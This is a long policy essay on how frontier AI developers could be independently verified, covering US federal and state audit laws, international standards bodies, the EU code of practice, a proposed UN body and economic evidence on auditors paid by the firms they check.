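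The public gets a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain each kind of redaction. The Under Secretary reviews any redactions that officials think go too far.

The Under Secretary must revoke the license of a verifier that misled the government about its plan, seriously departed from it, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier also loses its license if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it shows that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. This exception is well designed because it gives the verifier a strong reason to write down every problem it finds.

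The procedure is weaker when the danger is serious but not imminent. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a report, but not for ignoring the verifier's advice. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations require some repairs, a developer could publish a bad finding, describe modest repairs and keep selling the model.

### What each law compels

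State laws on AI verification differ so much that counting them together is misleading. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the enacted and proposed laws. Only Illinois has passed one that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor.

| Law | Who designates verifiers | Must developers get a check? | From when |
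|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register of auditors | No, but unregistered auditors may not do the audits it covers | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, which may pick up to five | No | Pilot, under a law passed in May 2026 |
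| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses a competent auditor | Yes, every year | 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; it orders a study of the idea | No | Enacted in April 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, for very large developers, with a report at least every six months | Within a year of the first license for a verifier able to take clients |

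The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted report, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary and the US attorney general demand the full text.

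The FRONTIER Act may prevent Illinois's audit from ever happening. It would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors name the Illinois law among the statutes they want to preempt. The bill would replace the Illinois audit with an annual audit of whether each large developer follows its own framework, in addition to the licensed check for the very largest. SB 813 would probably survive because it puts no duty on developers.

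California's register of auditors also became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the company soon afterward therefore has an obvious reason to be lenient.

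### Who writes the criteria?

A laboratory that tests kettles checks them against a limit set by someone else. An AI verifier without such a limit has to set its own, and two honest verifiers might choose very different ones.

In Illinois, the developer writes most of the criteria. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address, such as how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied. A developer with lenient thresholds and good records would probably pass. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to gather evidence but not how well a developer should contain an AI agent.

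California's verifiers will propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will judge applicants' competence and independence, and will consider existing standards when deciding what to ask of them. The law sets up accreditation but creates no safety standard for the verifiers to apply.

California nearly did more. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 1 July 2026 would have created a state commission to write two tiers of standards, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Minimum compliance standards would have covered what state law requires. "Advanced safety standards" would have described systems that substantially exceed those requirements and reflect emerging best practice, which comes close to a best-in-class standard. Private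 verifiers would have applied these advanced standards.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The trade group TechNet warned that developers would face conflicting definitions of best practice in different states. Both had a point, although the analysis suggested that working groups could supply the missing expertise. By the time the bill passed at the end of August, the legislature had dropped the commission and both tiers. One supporter, the Omidyar Network, had described a system in which California would set the outcomes and accredited experts would verify them, but the final law keeps the experts without setting any outcomes.

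Connecticut is closer to the original idea because the state is to set the risk standards that its verifiers apply. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and for the checks, while verifiers would propose the detailed measurements. The bill defines success as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk.

That definition would be hard to apply consistently. A verifier would have to estimate, for example, the value of faster drug discovery and weigh it against the chance that the same model helps somebody make a pathogen. The verifier could accept more danger from a more useful model. These are political judgments, and the bill would leave many of them to private firms. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly want lawmakers, not verifiers, to decide which risks need intervention.

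In Hadfield and Clark's approach, competing rules are an advantage because several private regulators can try different methods and the best can spread. But someone has to tell which method is best, and that could take a very long time when catastrophes are rare.

### A design for stricter audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a thorough audit of an AI company as a whole, including its computer security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, the auditor would test the company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice.

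The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organization. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI, with the leading developers moving to level 2 soon.

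These levels would help buyers and insurers, who currently can't tell a serious investigation from a week of reading documents. But they measure how sure the auditor is of its findings, so a company could receive a high level for an audit that found its safeguards were poor.

A model's software and users can change within days, so auditors would also state their assumptions, and their findings would lapse automatically when an assumption stopped being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, with automatic monitoring of the model.

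The proposal includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to keep the auditors honest, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such an overseer is probably necessary, but it weakens the claim that nobody would have to trust a single body, because the public would have to trust the overseer. Still, the overseer would have a smaller job than a body that tested every model itself.

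Some of the proposal's 48 authors would benefit if governments adopted it, including staff of Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The authors also include academics with less obvious stakes, and not every author endorses every claim.

### The easiest verifier

Competition could make verifiers more lenient, even though it is meant to make them better. If one verifier wants six weeks with a new model and another wants two, a developer racing a rival to market will prefer the second, and the first will learn to work faster. Banks could choose among credit-rating agencies in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. The pressure would be especially strong in AI because few companies are large enough to fall under the strictest part of the FRONTIER Act, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a large share of its income.

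Minimum criteria are one answer. If the Under Secretary required six weeks of testing, no licensed verifier could offer only two. The requirement would have to be specific, since a verifier can meet a vague rule with very little work. Verifiers would still compete to do no more than the minimum, so this works better for a minimum standard than for a best-in-class one.

Liability could lead verifiers to look harder for dangers, since they might have to pay for the ones they missed. But the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct. A careless verifier would owe nothing, and a company couldn't sue over destroyed property even if the misconduct was willful.

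Some protection from liability is reasonable for verifiers because one catastrophe could cost many times what a small verifier is worth. Without a limit, few firms might enter the business, and insurers might refuse to cover them. A cap on damages would address this while leaving verifiers something to lose. SB 813 handles developers' liability better. A court may consider that a company passed an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case, so a certificate from a notoriously lenient verifier may not help much.

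The threat of losing a license works only if the government is willing to carry it out. If one of three licensed firms failed, revoking its license would leave two to do all the work, perhaps just as several new models were due. Officials might give the firm another chance instead. Congress's auditors would report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they seemed, which would at least give Congress early warning of a shortage.

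Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. This is a better safeguard, and the Act's supporters could emphasize it more. If a different firm did this for a random sample of reports, a lenient verifier would run a real risk of being caught. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms for auditors, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a shorter or more lenient audit.

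Political pressure could still reach the verifiers through their licenses. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would decide whether a verifier's methods had become obsolete. An administration in a dispute with a developer could threaten a verifier that kept approving the developer's models. Hiding a finding would be harder than at the government's own center, because the law would require publication. Licensing by several governments would offer more protection, since a verifier that lost its federal license could still work for California or Connecticut.

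### Too narrow, and too few people

Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but think legislators have designed it for the wrong customers. Most of the laws and bills focus on frontier developers and catastrophes, but a hospital or employer that uses AI needs to know whether it works in that setting, which a test of the underlying model can't show. The same model might be used to draft emails, which needs no outside check, or to screen job applicants, which might need one. A finding should therefore apply to one version of a system in one use, and a new version should get a new review.

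This criticism is right about everyday harms, but it is less clear that the same organizations should handle them. A team good at detecting whether a model can help build a weapon may know nothing about hiring. Kalkar and colleagues work mostly for organizations concerned with evaluating AI, and those organizations would get more work if the remit expanded. Separate licenses for separate risks might serve both groups of customers better.

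Their point about the small pool of evaluators is harder to answer. Few people can evaluate frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the developers or share friends and opinions with people who work there. Five licensed firms could therefore make the same mistake even if none had a financial conflict. The overlap is hard to avoid because experience at a developer, such as Brundage's at OpenAI, is part of what makes an auditor useful. Kalkar and colleagues want governments to pay for training and to test evaluators' skills, as forensic laboratories do. That would take years, but Illinois expects competent auditors by 2028.

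Verifiers also need access, which is harder to get the further they are from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its own automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't supply it reliably or on time. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share information with whoever checks a system built on their models, and would have an arbitrator settle disputes. A verifier could also return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding documents. This change would cost almost nothing, and every law that requires an audit should include it. Some developers already place evaluators inside their offices, which improves access but may make the evaluators less independent.

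### What the polls measured

In Fathom's 2025 polling, 56% of Americans said they would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI, 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organizations, and 70% thought them an important first step. Kalkar and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of public demand. But Fathom promotes such organizations, and most respondents had probably never heard of them before the pollster described them, so the last two figures may mostly reflect the description.

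Quinnipiac University, which pays for its own polls and has no bill to promote, found in 2026 that 86% favored requiring "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if AI advanced more slowly. This is better evidence that people don't want companies to judge themselves. It doesn't help much in choosing among the alternatives, because neither poll, as Kalkar and colleagues report it, asked whether people would prefer independent experts at a government institute, on a consensus standards committee or at a licensed private firm.

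## The case for formal consensus standards and an international body

Licensed verifiers need criteria to check developers against, and most of the American laws leave those criteria to the verifiers or the developers themselves. Consensus standards bodies such as ISO exist to write such criteria. Most of their committee members work for somebody who cares about the result, but supporters argue that the procedure creates balance even if the members aren't impartial. If engineers from rival firms have argued over a text and dozens of countries have then voted on it, the text is unlikely to favor any one firm or country by much.

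A strong argument against relying on a single institute is that one commerce secretary could redirect the American center, whose aims include dominating international standards, while no single official can change an ISO standard. A country that wants different wording has to persuade other countries, most of which have no frontier developer to protect. Foreign governments also have a reason to use ISO standards, because World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

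### How ISO writes a standard

Suppose Japan's national standards body wants a standard for containing AI agents during tests. It sends a proposal to the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and the countries active on that committee have about three months to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and several countries must offer experts to do the work.

The experts form a working group, where they speak for themselves rather than for their countries. They revise drafts until they reach consensus, which for ISO means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. National bodies then comment on a committee draft, usually for two months or more.

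Next, all ISO member countries have 12 weeks to vote on a nearly finished draft. It passes if two-thirds of the active countries vote yes and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, members have eight weeks to vote again on the final text. The process usually takes about three years, and ISO reviews each standard at least every five years. If a committee had started work when Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, it would be finishing about now.

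Each country decides how to vote by consulting its own "mirror committee" of companies, academics and other interested parties. A company that wants to influence the international vote can therefore start in its home country, or in any other country where it has an office.

### How a European standard gains legal force

CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps, with a public enquiry and then a formal vote of national bodies, but their standards can also have a role in EU law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks and allow for human oversight, but it says little about how, so the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to fill in the details with a "harmonised standard".

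The European Commission explained the rest of the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Commission officials check the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators treat it as complying with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show compliance another way. Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

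This gives a public authority the final say on a text that private parties wrote, and the Commission has used that power. ISO and the IEC already had a standard for managing AI within an organization, ISO/IEC 42001, and large American companies wanted Europe to adopt it. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it defined risk as risk to the organization, while the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who worked on both committees said that ISO's definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

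### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, tried to identify who was writing the AI standards. The joint committee, JTC 21, publishes no list of members, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from conference pages and other people's posts. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

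The list of experts is incomplete, since the Commission said there were more than 200. Consultants also seem more likely than others to mention the committee online, because they sell their knowledge of standards and have an obvious reason to advertise it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a difference between groups.

In January 2025 the Commission agreed that industry was still the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. In a later reply to the ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right if enough consultants described themselves as independent, since without the consultants, corporations account for only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list. Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire results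 are on a platform that requires a login.

Company employees were a majority, but not necessarily a united one. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, in businesses as different as telecoms and medical devices. But a few multinationals sent several people each, including Microsoft and IBM, with four current employees each. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries say much the same thing, then realizing that they all had the same line manager.

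That story is a serious problem for the argument from many national votes. The national committees look no better balanced. Civil society held 4% of the places on France's AI committee and two of the 89 on Britain's. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. The consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups that the EU pays to take part have no vote.

They do have some influence over the drafts. The small-business group leads the working group writing the standards on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' confederation runs a task group on inclusiveness. Consumer groups, unions and children's rights advocates all attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, along with about 200 other participants, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). JTC 21's chair at the time of the count, Sebastian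 Hallensleben, still thought large corporations had an advantage in resources even when nonprofits mobilized everything they had.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the membership. When participants use what they learned in meetings, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else took part or whom those people work for. Even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed an expert, so they can't tell from the records that seven national experts share an employer.

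Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. The ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and said that standards get a meaningful review before approval, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had objected that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut out AI companies and their expertise. That is a fair objection to those rules, but the standards bodies could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone.

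### The missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, and the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. They were due by August 2025, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone held up work on quality management for more than a year. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

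In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on any draft that did well in the public enquiry and leaving the comments from the enquiry for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure", but it was an awkward choice for bodies whose claim to neutrality rests on procedure.

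The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, seems to have gone to a formal vote anyway. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the vote closed on 11 June 2026. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as drafts.

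By then the EU had changed the law to fit the delay. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties themselves did not change. When the Commission proposed the postponement, it gave the missing standards as a main reason.

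Some committee members suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing the work because they preferred ISO's weaker texts. Nobody has proved this, but a company that dislikes a rule can benefit from a long argument over its wording, even if it loses, when the delay keeps the rule from applying.

### A packed vote at ISO

The best-known attempt to pack an ISO vote was over a format for office documents. In 2006 ISO and the IEC approved OpenDocument, a format that IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Governments were starting to ask for files in standard formats, and Microsoft wanted the same status for its own format, Office Open XML. Ecma International, an industry standards group, submitted Office Open XML's specification of more than 6,000 pages through a fast track that skips the early drafting stages.

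In Sweden, more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the national committee just before its vote and swung the result to yes. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, an offer the company called a mistake. The Swedish body annulled the result and abstained. Its official reason for the annulment was that one member had voted more than once. About ten countries also became active members of the international committee shortly before the deadline, and most of them voted yes. IBM lobbied hard against approval.

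The format still failed when the vote closed in September 2007. Of the active countries that voted, 53% supported it, well short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, just over the limit. Delegates then met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle about 1,000 proposed responses to the criticisms, and decided most of them in one ballot without discussion. By the end of March, enough countries had changed their votes for the format to pass, with 75% of active countries in favor and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals.

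Supporters of consensus standards can take some comfort from the first vote, because the two thresholds blocked approval and Microsoft had to accept many corrections. But packing a national committee cost little more than membership fees, much as it had for steel conduit makers in 1980. Developers would have more reason to pack committees over a strict standard for frontier AI, because it could cost them far more than a rival document format would have cost Microsoft.

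### A code with independent authors

None of the European standards described so far sets rules specifically for frontier models. The AI Act covers general-purpose models separately. Until harmonised standards exist, it lets their developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The EU could therefore try a different way of writing rules.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, wrote the code and decided what went into it. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that developers got workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend.

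The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. Under the final code, developers must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

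About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer signed at the start.

The code took about ten months from the first meeting, while the European committee took more than five years from its founding to get one standard into the Official Journal. The code was faster partly because it left things vague. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to read a single commitment, which concerns who inside a company answers for risk. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist of the kind an auditor could use, but it was published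 15 months after the code.

I think independent authorship is the better model for frontier AI, at least for a first text.

The chairs had no product to sell, rival developers could all argue with them, and a company could not have gained anything by packing a meeting, because no vote decided the text. The weak point is that the Commission picks who writes the text, so foreign developers have to trust the Commission. The Commission also enforces the result, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

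### A referee at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, twenty countries and the EU asked the United Nations for a body that could verify whether AI developers comply with safety rules and convene governments when AI systems cross defined levels of capability (Linford, 2026, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*). The United States and China did not join the request.

Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has been building its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July with 29 signatory countries,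 according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

OpenAI proposed a US-led forum instead, which in Altman's version would certify both companies and countries. This has a practical advantage, since most frontier developers are American and the US government could get inspectors into their facilities. But the forum would be much less neutral, because it would be led by the country with the most to lose from a strict standard and was proposed by a company it would certify. China would be unlikely to accept its certificates.

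Poorer countries worry instead about access to AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Even countries without a frontier developer have a stake in who gets to use the models, so a UN body would still have many conflicting interests.

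### Neutral, or merely deadlocked?

The answer depends on whether the body writes standards or verifies compliance. A standard can spread even if the largest country doesn't adopt it. International accounting standards did, although the United States still requires its own companies to use American rules. If the EU and twenty other countries made an AI standard a condition of sale, American and Chinese developers would have to meet it or give up those markets.

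Verification is different because inspectors need access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual template for a UN watchdog, and its inspections grew after 1970 because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers never had to open their own arsenals to it. An AI agency would need to inspect the leading countries themselves, since their companies own the most dangerous models. Without American and Chinese consent, it could test models that companies chose to release abroad, but not those they were still training or using only internally.

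If the United States and China both joined, each would probably want a veto, which could leave the agency formally neutral but unable to report anything that mattered. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from GCSP, is more hopeful, arguing that governments are converging on four extreme risks and on testing models before release. Governments do seem to agree on the subjects, but agreeing on a limit or on whose inspectors may check it is much harder. The two countries have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, which suggests that they will cooperate where neither has to let the other inspect its laboratories.

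The United States and China are already members of ISO, and neither has a veto. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked in early 2025, an executive from Huawei's research arm chaired the international AI committee, and the American national standards body ran its secretariat. That committee could write a shared definition of a control incident, or a common method for testing agents, without waiting for a treaty. It couldn't send inspectors to check compliance, and it is doubtful that its members would agree to anything stricter than a minimum.

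## Whether the source of money changes what a checker reports

Under the White House accord, each AI developer will hire and pay its own auditor. Economists have studied this kind of arrangement in other industries, and their evidence is better than the evidence on the other disputes about AI standards.

Who pays an auditor might affect what the auditor reports. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep it for five more years. This year the client deserves to fail. If the auditor says so, the client will hire somebody else, which costs the auditor $1 million. If the auditor reports a pass, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, and the penalty would be $5 million. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000, which is half of what the auditor would lose by reporting the failure.

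Suppose a public office assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee. The client can't dismiss the auditor, so an honest report costs the auditor nothing, while a false pass still carries an expected penalty of $500,000. The client could still offer a bribe larger than that, such as $600,000. But if the office re-checks enough reports to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected penalty rises to $1 million, which is more than the bribe.

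Real auditors may not calculate like this. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors unconsciously come to favor the clients who hire them. A larger penalty would do little to reduce a bias the auditor isn't aware of, but taking the choice of auditor away from the client might reduce it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

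Even before the trial, there was reason to think some auditors under the old arrangement were selling reports without taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for the new arrangement and left the other 240 as they were. The new arrangement had four parts:

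- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

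The engineers also re-measured a sample of plants under the old arrangement, where the auditors did not expect their readings to be checked. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did.

The auditors' false readings also tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

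| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, pooled fee and re-checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false passes by 80%, but some remained, as the table's second row shows.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The same firms could evidently do honest work when they had reason to, so the difference probably wasn't just a result of better auditors volunteering for the new arrangement.

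About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

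The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on honest reports about them. It threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was just over the limit.

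The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment contributed by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if there were no re-checks, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose their own auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped too. Funds raised for the study paid for the pool, so the trial didn't test a levy on the plants.

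The regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). Plants across Gujarat now pay a fixed levy for each audit, and software picks the auditor at random so that neither plants nor officials can influence the choice.

India's national government has copied only part of this. The rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a project's own developer assigns, which seems inconsistent with random assignment. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that almost half of the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so even honest reports may go unread.

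### Italian towns: a new way to choose, the same payer

Italy changed who chooses its towns' auditors, but the towns kept paying them. Professional auditors must approve every town's accounts, and until 2011 the mayor could pick them. During the European debt crisis, the national government switched to random assignment, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015.

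In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared towns that switched early to randomly assigned auditors with towns still waiting to switch. Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. Both figures fell to about 1%. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor raised their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%, mainly by collecting property tax from people who had been avoiding it. Mayors may have tolerated the avoidance because those people voted.

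The timing of the switch depended on old contract dates that mayors couldn't control, so the comparison is fairly convincing even though this wasn't a randomized trial. But the study measured towns' finances, not the honesty of audit reports. The result still suggests that the power to choose and reappoint an auditor matters a great deal, even when the source of the money stays the same.

Random assignment can match an auditor with a client that the auditor doesn't understand. Vannutelli found that the reform worked best where mayors had probably captured their auditors, but also that it worked better when the new auditor had more expertise. The reform also met opposition, and in 2019 large towns won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

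### Bond ratings: a new payer

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s, American investors paid for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies and governments that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Because the two agencies switched at different times, researchers can compare their ratings to see whether the source of payment affected them.

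Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's grades for the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

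According to the published abstract, S&P's grades rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality. The rise was small, at a fifth of a category, and higher grades aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. But if S&P was just correcting that, it is hard to see why it would have done so only where it had more to gain.

The agencies' best-known failure came later, in rating mortgage securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the US government's inquiry into the financial crisis. Payment by issuers doesn't fully explain this, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But banks' freedom to shop among the agencies probably contributed.

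More competition between checkers may not help. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the rise of Fitch as a third credit rating agency alongside Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In the industries where Fitch grew most, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and the grades became less informative. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies with a poor S&P grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

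One explanation is that an agency gains less from a good reputation when its profits are shrinking. An agency that expects to earn large fees for decades has reason to protect its reputation. If a rival is going to take much of that business anyway, the agency is more tempted to please its current client, particularly since investors may need years to find out that a grade was wrong.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argue that unobserved differences between industries produced it, and find no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they control for those differences. Their finding doesn't directly address the one about defaults, but it makes the case against competition weaker than the case against payment by issuers. Supporters of competing AI verifiers can fairly say that the question is open,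 but they would have trouble claiming that competition makes checkers stricter, since neither study found that it did.

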